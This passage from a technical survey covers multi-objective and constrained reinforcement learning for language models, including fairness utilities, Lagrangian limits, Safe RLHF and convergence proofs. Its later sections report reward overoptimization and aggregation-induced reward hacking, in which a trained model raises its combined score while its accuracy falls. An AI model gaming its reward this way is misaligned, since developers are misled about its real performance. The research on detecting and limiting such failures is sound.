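where the entries of $\mathbf{u}$ are not negative and add up to 1. Since the best values $V_i^*$ are also unknown, the algorithm has to estimate them too. It repeats four steps:

1. It multiplies each $u_i$ by $\exp(\eta\lambda_i\times\text{estimated shortfall}_i)$ and rescales, so the objective with the largest weighted shortfall gains influence.
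2. For each objective, it updates a separate policy that pursues only that objective, which gives an estimate of $V_i^*$.
3. It updates the main policy to maximize an ordinary weighted sum with weights $u_i\lambda_i$.
4. It runs all these policies to collect data. The value estimates include a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, which encourages exploration.

The algorithm solves a nonlinear problem through a series of weighted sums. In the example with equal $\lambda_i$, when the main policy gets (10, 0), the second objective has the whole shortfall, and its influence grows until (0, 10) scores higher. The main policy then switches to (0, 10), and the first objective's influence grows. The final policy is a mixture that picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random, and in this example it approaches (5, 5).

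For $m$ objectives, $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the number of episodes needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $mH^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many episodes. A variant explores the environment once, without knowing the weights, and then computes a policy for any weights from the stored data. The number of episodes it needs grows as $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. Going by these formulas alone, with ten steps and two objectives, exploring once takes fewer episodes in total than exploring separately for each weight setting when there are more than about 50 settings.

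These guarantees cover problems small enough for the program to list every state and action. Qiu and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open question.

### Thresholds under random transitions

Some users want one objective to reach a minimum level and care about the others only after that. Thresholded lexicographic ordering turns this into a rule for choosing actions. As Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, sets out, the algorithm caps each estimated value at its threshold $t_i$,

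$$\hat Q_i(s,a)=\min\big(Q_i(s,a),\,t_i\big),$$

and compares actions on the first objective. If they tie, it compares them on the next one, and so on to the last objective, which has no cap. Actions that all meet the first threshold tie on that objective, so a surplus there earns nothing. The rule can reach policies on nonconvex parts of the front, and Dornheim trains one network that takes the thresholds as an input, so that a user can change them later.

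The rule is meant for episodes of limited length in which the objectives with thresholds give reward only at the end. Vamplew and colleagues designed a problem, Space Traders, that meets both conditions but on which the rule still fails. A ship flies from its home planet to another planet and back. On each leg, it can take a slow indirect route that always succeeds, a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The goal is the shortest average time with a success rate above 88%. The table shows four of the nine deterministic policies.

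| Outward leg | Return leg | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |

The best deterministic policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, but thresholded Q-learning doesn't find it. At the far planet, both return routes have a success rate above 88%, so they tie, and the algorithm picks the direct route because it is faster. With that choice fixed, only the indirect route out keeps the overall success rate above the threshold. The algorithm therefore ends up with the second policy in the table, which is dominated because it has the same success rate as the best policy but takes 5.4 units longer.

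Adding the accrued reward to the state doesn't help, because any ship that reaches the far planet has received no success reward yet, whichever way it came. If every ship arrives, an 88% success rate on the return leg is enough. If 10% of ships are lost on a direct flight out, the return leg has to succeed more than $0.88/0.9\approx98\%$ of the time, and only the indirect route is that safe. The right choice at the far planet therefore depends on what happens in other episodes, which an agent can't tell from its own state and history.

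Vamplew and colleagues trace the problem to earlier work on planning by Bryce and colleagues, who wanted to minimize cost with a success rate of at least 60%. In their example, a plan leads to one branch 20% of the time and to another 80% of the time. On the rare branch, one option costs 50 and always succeeds, while the other costs 10 and succeeds half the time. On the common branch, the better option costs 30 and succeeds 75% of the time. Applying the 60% threshold to each branch separately rules out the option that costs 10, so the average total cost is 35. Choosing that option would reduce the average total cost to 27 and still give an overall success rate of 70%.

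Several remedies exist, each with a drawback. Switching to ESR removes the conflict, but the ship then has to succeed in every episode, which takes 22 units of time. Another option is to choose a policy at random at the start, taking the fourth in the table 65% of the time and the first 35%. This gives a success rate of 90.25% and an average time of 13.2, better than any deterministic policy that meets the threshold, but some users will dislike such variable behaviour. An algorithm can also keep a set of value vectors for every state and choose among them at the start, but it must then work out which later actions achieve the chosen vector, and such sets are hard to combine with neural networks. A planner that knows the transition probabilities can compare the branches directly, and policy-search methods adjust the whole policy at once. The constrained methods in the next section treat the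 required success rate as a limit on the average.

### Fairness utilities

When each objective is the welfare of a person or group, designers often borrow utility functions from economics. Max-min counts only the worst-off. Nash welfare multiplies the values, or takes their geometric mean, which ranks policies in the same way. The generalized Gini welfare function sorts the values from lowest to highest and gives the lowest value the largest weight:

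$$f(\mathbf{v})=\sum_i\omega_i\,v_{(i)},\qquad v_{(1)}\le v_{(2)}\le\dots,\qquad \omega_1>\omega_2>\dots>0.$$

These weights depend on rank rather than on any particular objective, so moving a small amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one always raises the total. The table compares the functions, with Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Utility | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (3, 12) | Coin toss between extremes, SER | Coin toss, ESR |
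|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 5 | 4 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Gini welfare | 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 5 | 2 |

The minimum ranks (4, 4) above (3, 12), while Nash and Gini welfare rank (3, 12) higher because one person's large gain outweighs the other's small loss. Changing the units of one objective never changes the Nash welfare ranking, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. But Nash welfare needs positive values and a meaningful zero point, which scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model don't have. The minimum and Gini welfare need both people's values to be on comparable scales.

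If policies may be stochastic, the best attainable minimum can also be found by searching over weighted sums:

$$\max_\pi\min_i V_i^\pi=\min_{\mathbf{w}}\max_\pi\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi.$$

With the two extremes, the best weighted score is the larger of $10w$ and $10(1-w)$. Its lowest value is 5, at $w=0.5$, which equals the minimum that the coin toss achieves. The search finds the right weights but not the right policy, because every mixture of the two extremes scores 5 at those weights.

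Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to maximize Gini welfare for many different weights. They claim that the convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weighted sum, always contains a policy with the highest Gini welfare. The claim holds under SER if the agent may mix policies from the set at random, but not for deterministic policies. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy worth (4, 4) has a welfare of 4, but the coverage set contains only the two extremes, each with a welfare of 2. A coin toss between the extremes has a welfare of 5. Their proof finds a best policy in the set for each order of the objectives, but these can be different policies, and maximizing Gini welfare requires one policy that does well under every order.

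Siddique and colleagues also recommend giving the agent its accrued rewards. In their example, an agent has received (10, 0) and can now take (0, 10) or (5, 5). If only future rewards count, the first option has a welfare of 2 and the second has 5. With past rewards included, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), with welfares of 10 and 7, so the first option is better. The example shows that the learning rule must include the accrued reward to rank the two actions correctly. They present it as a case for policies with memory, but a memoryless policy that always takes (0, 10) in this state also reaches a welfare of 10. A policy needs memory only if the accrued reward can differ between visits to the same state, as in the game with (1, 0) and (0, 1).

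Siddique and colleagues tested three versions on balancing the populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource, and advertising seven products. All three versions had higher Gini welfare than the earlier methods on every task, but this is partly because the earlier methods had other goals, so the differences between the versions are more informative. In resource gathering, replacing the weighted sum in an existing algorithm with Gini welfare changed the hypervolume from 1.75 million to 1.69 million, which is within the variation between runs. Adding accrued rewards raised it to 2.04 million, and adding random action choice raised it to 2.44 million. In the advertising task, all of these versions had nearly the same hypervolume, between 10.5 and 10.6 billion.

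### Following the slope of the utility

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, in the direction that increases its score. For SER with a smooth utility function, the chain rule gives that direction:

$$\nabla_\theta f(\mathbf{V}(\theta))=\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial V_i}\,\nabla_\theta V_i(\theta).$$

Each update is therefore a weighted-sum update, and the weights are the slopes of $f$ at the policy's current values. For example, the logarithm of Nash welfare, $\log V_1+\log V_2$, has slopes $1/V_1$ and $1/V_2$. For a policy with values (8, 2), the weights are 0.125 and 0.5, so a point on the second objective counts four times as much as a point on the first. If training moves the policy to (6, 5), this ratio falls to 1.2.

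A utility function is concave if the utility of an average is never lower than the average of the utilities, as with all the fairness functions above. The values of stochastic policies form a convex set, so every local maximum of a concave function on that set is also a global maximum. This is not guaranteed when a neural network can represent only some policies. For ESR, the algorithm can treat each episode like one long response and use $f(\mathbf{G})$ as its only reward. The policy should also receive the reward accrued so far as an input.

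The slopes have to come from estimated values, and this can cause trouble. If the true value of an objective is 2 and the estimate is 0.5, the Nash weight is 2 instead of 0.5, four times too large. Ambadkar and colleagues met this problem and several others when they tried to build nonlinear rules into PPO. They describe four attempts:

- **Smooth maximum.** They replaced the weighted sum of the objectives' training terms $L_i$ with $\frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_i\exp(\tau w_iL_i)$. With a small $\tau$, this behaved like the weighted sum, and with a large $\tau$ it put nearly all the weight on one objective and made training unstable. They found no value that worked across environments.
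- **Distance to a target.** They added the gap between a known good solution and the current value estimate to each advantage. The gap is the same for every action in a state, so it contains no information about which action is better.
- **Nash weights.** They weighted each objective by one over its margin above a worst-case value. Errors in the value estimates produced large, erratic weights. Limiting the weights made training steadier but lost the Nash property.
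- **Selective nonlinearity.** They applied a nonlinear rule only where PPO's limit on updates was inactive. The set of affected objectives kept changing, so the training signal jumped.

Ambadkar and colleagues conclude that any transformation whose strength depends on the data interferes with PPO's limit on policy updates, which is suited to updates proportional to the advantage. They recommend keeping the weighted sum and acknowledge that their method can't reach nonconvex parts of a Pareto front. They describe the failures without scores, so readers can't tell how severe they were.

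The conclusion is also broader than the evidence supports. The terms $L_i$ in the smooth maximum measure how much the current update improves each objective, not how much reward the objective gets. With standardized advantages, they all start each update near zero, whether the policy's value is (8, 2) or (2, 8), so this rule can't reliably protect the objective that is doing worst. The Nash weights used value estimates for each state, while the chain rule gives one set of weights based on the value of the whole policy. Ambadkar and colleagues tried a single global estimate, which stabilized the weights, but they rejected it because the weights no longer adapted to each situation. For SER, that version is the closest of their attempts to the correct gradient.

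PPO can also work with a nonlinear rule outside its loss. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on simulated city-planning problems, in which an agent assigns resources to demands one step at a time. They applied smooth Chebyshev scalarization to the reward vector, so PPO received a single number as usual. This avoids the additivity problem because each reward vector describes the whole current allocation, and the evaluation counts only the final one. They didn't know the best possible value of each objective, so they used the highest value seen so far, which can make training less stable when a new maximum appears.

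Jiang and colleagues compared their system with three others on 16 problems, measuring the share of the ideal hypervolume that each one reached. On two of the hardest problems, both with nonconvex fronts and sparse rewards, PPO with smooth Chebyshev scalarization scored highest, but only 0.28 and 0.30. Pareto set learning came second on those two, with 0.21 and 0.20, though the results varied so much between runs that the order is uncertain. It was the best method on 10 of the 16 problems. Jiang and colleagues also tried other nonlinear rules with PPO and found the smooth Chebyshev rule the most robust on strongly nonconvex fronts. Their results show that PPO can train with a nonlinear reward, but a rule that can select every Pareto-optimal policy in theory may find few of them in practice.

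### Whether one scalar reward is enough

Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs more than one reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward Is Enough* that maximizing a single reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. For instance, a squirrel that maximizes food has to learn to recognize nuts, move through trees and remember where it buried the nuts. On this view, the agent learns to balance subgoals in whatever way serves the reward, so nobody has to specify the balance.

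Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). They accept reward maximization as a framework but deny that the reward can always be one number. They argue that animals have several separate reward signals, and that an agent with separate rewards can adapt faster when priorities change. They also argue that it is unsafe to give a powerful agent a single reward, because the agent may pursue that reward at the expense of everything its designers left out of it.

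The two sides partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities can emerge from pursuing one reward, while Vamplew and colleagues also ask whether people can state what they want as a single reward. The training recipes described earlier support Silver and colleagues on ability, since they produce capable language models using one number per response. But they don't show whether one number can express the trade-off a user wants.

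In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out mathematically when a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, can rank policies in the same way as a given task does. They concluded that it can't for most tasks of the three kinds in the title. With several objectives, a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on expected returns only if that ranking is equivalent to one given by a weighted sum. A modal task concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does, for example always remaining able to return to its starting point.

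The coin toss shows why no scalar reward can express the minimum under SER. The policies with expected returns (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have a utility of 0, so a scalar reward that expresses the task must give them equal values. A coin toss between them gets the average of those values, which is the same value again. But its utility under SER is 5, so the reward can't reproduce the ranking. The argument doesn't assume that the reward is Markov, so it also rules out rewards that depend on the whole history.

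Under ESR, a reward of $f(\mathbf{c})$ at the end of the episode expresses the minimum exactly, provided that the accrued reward is part of the state. Whether one scalar reward is enough depends on which criterion the user cares about, what the state includes, and whether the reward has to stay fixed. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm, for example, finds the balanced mixture using only scalar rewards, but it changes the weights in every round.

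### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument that a weighted sum is the right utility function. He assumed that each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. By the third premise, the social value of a prospect depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. The list for a coin toss between two prospects is the average of their lists, and its social value is the average of their social values. The only functions that always preserve averages in this way are weighted sums plus a constant. To apply the argument to reinforcement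 learning, we replace each person with an objective.

The main objection is that a reward is a measurement and need not be anyone's expected-utility function. Suppose a brevity reward is minus the number of tokens in a response. A 1,000-token response has the same expected reward as a coin toss between 10 tokens and 1,990, but a user has no reason to be indifferent between them. If the user's real utility for length is $u_1(r_1)$, Harsanyi's theorem supports a sum such as $w_1u_1(r_1)+w_2u_2(r_2)$, which is generally nonlinear in the rewards.

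Transforming the rewards doesn't help if the objectives are valuable only in combination. A coin toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) gives each objective an even chance of 10 or 0, and so does a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The third premise therefore requires the user to be indifferent between the two tosses. But a user who needs an answer to be both correct and readable gets a good answer half the time from the first toss and never from the second. Using the minimum as the utility under ESR also ranks the first toss higher. This keeps the premise that the overall ranking follows expected utility, but drops the premise that indifference on every objective means indifference overall.

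Taking the minimum under SER violates the premise that the overall ranking follows expected utility, since it gives two prospects a utility of 0 each but a coin toss between them a utility of 5. This can be reasonable when the objectives are the welfare of real people. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that tossing a coin for a prize can be fairer than giving it to one person, because the coin gives both people a chance.

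## Setting limits on some objectives in place of weights

The space-flight problem asked for the shortest average time with a success rate above 88%. Developers often describe their goals for a chatbot in a similar way, as maximum helpfulness with harm below some level. A constrained Markov decision process states such a goal directly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the researcher Csaba Szepesvári, defines it as a decision process with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict the choice of policy:

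$$\max_\pi V_0^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i^\pi\ge c_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

Here $V_0^\pi$ is the expected return on the main objective, and $c_i$ is the lowest acceptable expected return on objective $i$. To keep a quantity such as harm or length low, the designer reverses its sign.

### A weight that training finds

The usual way to solve this problem is to give each limit a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge0$ and form the Lagrangian:

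$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_0^\pi+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(V_i^\pi-c_i).$$

For fixed multipliers, the terms with $c_i$ are constants, so maximizing over policies is ordinary weighted-sum training with a weight of 1 on the main objective and $\lambda_i$ on each of the others. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It trains the policy for a while on the current weighted sum, $r_0+\sum_i\lambda_i r_i$.
2. It estimates each $V_i$ from recent episodes.
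3. It updates each multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_i-\eta\,(V_i-c_i)\big).$$

A multiplier rises while the policy misses the limit and falls while the policy meets it with room to spare, so it is a reward weight learned during training. It also adjusts to the reward's scale. If a developer doubles both the limit and every score on the objective it applies to, the right multiplier halves and the best policy stays the same.

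Suppose one policy scores 10 on the main objective and 0 on a second, another scores 0 and 10, and the second objective must reach at least 3. A mixture that picks the first policy with probability $p$ scores $10(1-p)$ on the second objective, so $p$ can be at most 0.7. The best mixture has $p=0.7$ and scores 7 on the main objective. In the Lagrangian with multiplier $\lambda$, the first policy scores $10-3\lambda$ and the second scores $7\lambda$, so the first is optimal when $\lambda<1$ and the second when $\lambda>1$. At $\lambda=1$, every mixture scores 7, including those that miss the limit, because the two policies lie on a flat face of the front.

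Suppose the algorithm starts at $\lambda=0$ with $\eta=0.1$ and finds the best policy in every round. The multiplier rises by 0.3 after each round with the first policy and falls by 0.7 after each round with the second, so it goes 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 0.4. The algorithm soon settles into a cycle of ten rounds, seven with the first policy and three with the second. The average rewards over the cycle are (7, 3), but a developer who stops after any one round has a policy with rewards of (10, 0) or (0, 10).

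### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Finding the right multiplier, fixing it and training once more may not produce a policy that meets the limit, because many policies can be optimal at that multiplier and only some of them meet the limit. Szepesvári explains this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move equally often, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, but she must also play each move equally often to keep Bob from exploiting her.

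Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with several steps. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Tossing a coin at every choice solves the problem. This policy is optimal only when both multipliers are 1, but then every location gives the same reward, so an agent that never leaves the first region scores just as well.

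To fix this, they train one policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and they keep updating the multipliers while the policy is in use. In the two-policy example, the ten-round cycle would run during deployment. They prove that the agent then meets its limits in the long run, with a loss on the main objective that shrinks with the step size. To use this method for a chatbot, the provider would have to score live responses, and the chatbot's answer to one user could depend on its recent answers to others.

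In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study a larger class of problems that includes constrained ones. They show that a single unchanging reward can't express this class, which fits the earlier conclusion that one scalar reward may be enough only if it can change during training.

Limits and weights differ more when policies must be deterministic. If we add a policy worth (4, 4) to the example and rule out mixtures, it becomes the best policy that meets the limit of 3, although no weighted sum selects it. The multiplier method can't find it either, because at $\lambda=1$ the new policy scores 5 and the other two score 7. A limit can single out a policy on a nonconvex part of the front, but the usual algorithm for limits can miss that policy because it still searches through weighted sums.

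A KL penalty removes the ties, as it does for fixed weights. If the two policies are two responses that the reference model produces equally often, the trained model gives the first response 70% of the time when the multiplier is 0.83 with $\beta=2$, or 0.99 with $\beta=0.1$.

### Limiting harm in a language model

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a chatbot. Crowdworkers labelled each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness data. Setting a limit requires a meaningful zero point, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack, so they added a term to the cost model's training loss that pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

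Their original goal was a cost of at most zero for every response. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. With $\bar C$ as a moving average of the cost and $c$ as the limit, the update is

$$\log\lambda_{k+1}=\log\lambda_k+\alpha\lambda_k(\bar C-c).$$

If $\lambda=1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and the average cost is 2 above the limit, the multiplier rises to 1.02. The policy update divides by $1+\lambda$, so the two objectives have weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

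The three rounds of training started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and reduced the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the limit alone, because the researchers collected new judgements in each round and, from the second round on, added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

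Dai and colleagues also compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still produced smaller improvements than the moving multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is surprising because a multiplier that settles becomes a fixed weight, and with a KL penalty that weight has only one best policy. The advantage must come from the path training took, or from a useful weight the seven settings missed.

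### Stopping a reward before it misleads

A limit can also keep a reward from rising too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched, for instance whether both were questions. The researchers used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human judgement. When they trained on either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

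They then fitted a surface to the results to predict quality for each combination of the two rewards. The best combination differed from the turning points in the separate runs. The score beyond which a reward stops tracking quality therefore depends on the other rewards. A developer who tests each reward model alone can set the wrong limits. In a direct comparison, limits taken from the surface gave better results than limits estimated separately.

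The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to the original while holding both rewards at their target levels. This requires a multiplier that can become negative, so that training pushes a reward back down when it overshoots. This version and one with minimum levels both beat fixed weights. The researchers used ten initial runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the limits, so neither approach had an advantage in trial runs. When they trained for three times as long, the version with target levels was more stable than the one with fixed weights.

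The targets had to be fairly accurate. Quality improved quickly but levelled off early when they were 10% too low, and it suffered when they were 10% too high because training pushed the rewards past their useful range. Moskovitz and colleagues also found the targets within a single run by adjusting them according to the quality score. This saves computation but still requires some measurement of the quality that the reward models only approximate.

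### Limits on how often people prefer a response

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply limits without training reward models, using a method called MOPO that learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that people prefer response $y$ to a typical alternative on the main objective, and let $q_k(y)$ be the same probability on another objective. MOPO maximizes the average of $p$, minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, while keeping the average of each $q_k$ at or above $b_k$. For given multipliers $\lambda_k$, the best policy has the same form as for a weighted sum of rewards, with $p(y)+\sum_k\lambda_k q_k(y)$ as the sum.

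The estimates of $q_k$ contain errors, so a policy that seems to meet a limit when evaluated on the training data may violate it in use. MOPO therefore applies the limit to a pessimistic estimate, which it gets by reweighting the data to make the policy look as bad as possible on objective $k$ while keeping the weighting close to the reference distribution. The derivation assumes that the trained policy and the reference can produce the same responses.

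In practice, the program sets each level $b_k$ automatically, updating it at regular intervals to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. This avoids a search over limits but also weakens them. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy starts at 60%, the limit allows it to fall to 54%, then to 48.6%. Because there is no fixed floor, the limit only controls how fast an objective can get worse.

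The table shows average scores for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for three objectives. The PARM method trains one model for many trade-offs and takes the user's weights as an input.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humor | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

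MOPO beat Rewards-in-Context on all three objectives but was less harmless than PARM, so MOPO and PARM represent different trade-offs. On a smaller model with two objectives, MOPO scored 0.29 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness, while PARM scored 0.28 and 0.24. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

### Making the last model converge

Agnihotri writes in the thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (December 2025), which includes MOPO, that multiplier methods often oscillate or enforce their limits only weakly. The classical guarantees cover the average of all the policies from training, but developers normally deploy the last version. To use the average, a developer would have to store many versions of the model and pick one at random for each response.

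Optimistic updates reduce the oscillation by extrapolating the shortfall one step ahead. If the shortfall from a limit was 3 in the previous round and is 1 now, an ordinary update raises the multiplier in proportion to the current shortfall of 1. An optimistic update uses $2\times1-3=-1$ instead, so it lowers the multiplier because the policy is closing the gap quickly. *ReLOAD* (2023) proved that optimistic updates make the last policy converge in constrained decision processes.

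Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, proved this for language models with a KL penalty in February 2026. Their problem combines both approaches, with a weighted sum of some objectives and minimum levels for others. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Some policy exceeds every limit by a positive margin.
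- All rewards are bounded.
- The reference model gives every possible response a positive probability.

If the algorithm can choose any distribution over responses, the distance of the last policy and multipliers from the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. For a neural network, the guarantee is weaker and requires further assumptions. The last model ends up within a distance of the optimum that depends on the errors in each update.

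In a small example, one response earns a reward of 1 and another earns 0, but the model may produce the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already produces it exactly 30% of the time, which is optimal. With step sizes of 0.6 and $\beta=0.05$, ordinary updates keep oscillating, while optimistic ones converge. In a linear approximation near the optimum, ordinary updates also converge when the step sizes are below about 0.24. Optimistic updates therefore allow faster training before oscillation starts.

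The larger experiment has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF* and deliberately chose step sizes that made the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored better on both objectives. But it applied optimism only to the multiplier and updated the policy with standard PPO, so the theorem doesn't cover it. They evaluated the results with learned reward and cost models, without human judges.

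### A level or an exchange rate

The methods ask different things of the people who use them.

| Approach | What a person supplies | What training finds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | An exchange rate between objectives | The level of each objective |
| Dai and colleagues | A limit on average cost | The multiplier |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | A quality measure to test against | Target levels and multipliers |
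| Agnihotri and colleagues | A main objective and the fraction of past performance to keep | Levels and multipliers |
| Li and colleagues | Weights for some objectives, levels for others | The multipliers |

A limit is easier to understand than a weight when the objective has natural units. A hospital can require that at least 99% of answers about drug doses be correct, or that answers average under 300 words, without deciding how many words a correct answer is worth. Agnihotri and colleagues make the same case by asking what weights of "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply.

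This advantage mostly disappears if the limit applies to a learned score. An average cost of −3 has no obvious meaning for a user. Under the cost model's assumptions, a response with that cost has about a 95% chance of being less harmful than a borderline one. But the cost models in the second and third rounds of *Safe RLHF* misclassified about 15% of test responses.

Setting a sensible level also requires some idea of what is achievable. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the example of a designer who wants to limit the effort of a robot's motors but can't tell in advance how much effort the task needs.

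A policy gets no credit for exceeding a limit. Suppose the available policies are worth (10, 0) and (9.9, 9), and the second objective must reach at least 3. The best mixture uses the second policy only a third of the time and is worth about (9.97, 3). Compared with always using the second policy, this mixture gives up 6 points on the second objective to gain less than 0.07 on the first, which few users would want.

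A developer can spot this mistake from the multiplier, which measures how much the main objective falls when the limit is raised by one point. In the original example, the multiplier is 1, and raising the limit from 3 to 4 lowers the main objective from 7 to 6. In the new example, the multiplier is about 0.01. After training, the developer can therefore show users both the limit they asked for and its multiplier, and let them revise the limit. Someone still has to judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, but having a number makes that easier.

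### Rare failures and impossible limits

A limit on average cost permits rare severe failures. Suppose 95% of responses have a cost of −4 and 5% have a cost of 10. The average is −3.3, which meets a limit of −3, although one response in twenty is seriously harmful. If the safe responses became safer, the model could produce more harmful ones and still meet the limit.

Easy prompts can also offset hard ones. In an example from Szepesvári, an agent starts in one of two states. In the right state, it earns 1 on both rewards. In the left state, it can either earn nothing or earn 1 on the main reward and lose 1 on the limited one. The limited reward must average at least 0 over the first step. If half the episodes start on the left, the agent can always choose the second option there. If three quarters do, it can choose that option only a third of the time. Similarly, adding harmless prompts to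 a chatbot's training data would allow more harm on the other prompts.

A developer can set a separate limit for each kind of prompt, or score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise, so that the average is the frequency of harm. Very rare failures remain a problem. If a failure happens once in 10,000 responses, about 90% of batches of 1,000 contain no example, so they provide almost no information for adjusting the multiplier. A gate on each response or a filter outside the model suits such failures better than a limit on an average.

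*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to *Safe RLHF* that replace its limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

A limit may also be impossible to meet. If the second objective must reach 12 and no policy gets more than 10, every round has a shortfall of at least 2 and the multiplier keeps rising. With $\eta=0.1$, the multiplier is at least 20 after 100 rounds, and the main objective has almost no effect on training. Several limits can conflict even if each is achievable alone. With policies worth (10, 0) and (0, 10), no mixture gives 6 on both objectives.

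With a single limit, the developer can check in advance whether the limit can be met by training on that objective alone and seeing how much reward the policy earns. With several limits, the check is a linear program if the problem is small, policies may be stochastic and all rewards have the same discount factor. Szepesvári notes that the check becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, if policies must be deterministic. For a large neural network, failure to meet a limit could also mean that training hasn't found a suitable policy or that the network can't represent one. Moskovitz and colleagues put an upper bound on the multiplier, which keeps the main objective from losing all influence on training. The developer then has to notice when the multiplier is stuck at its bound and decide which limit to relax.

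## Testing the result and tracing failures

Many failures in multi-reward training are harder to notice than a multiplier stuck at its bound, because the total reward keeps rising while one objective gets worse.

### What to report

Gains on some objectives can offset a loss on another, so the total may not show the loss. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards for accuracy, format and length, and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average scores out of 100.

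| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Weights adjusted during training | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The model trained with equal weights has the best average, although it solves far fewer problems than before training. Developers should therefore report each objective separately.

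Separate averages can still hide a difference between two models. Suppose two models receive scores from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and safety, and any score below 5 is a failure. Model A scores (8, 8) on 80% of its responses and (3, 3) on the other 20%. Model B scores (8, 8) on 60%, (3, 8) on 20% and (8, 3) on 20%.

| Model | Mean helpfulness | Mean safety | Equally weighted score | Fails helpfulness | Fails safety | Fails at least one |
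|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 20% | 20% | 40% |

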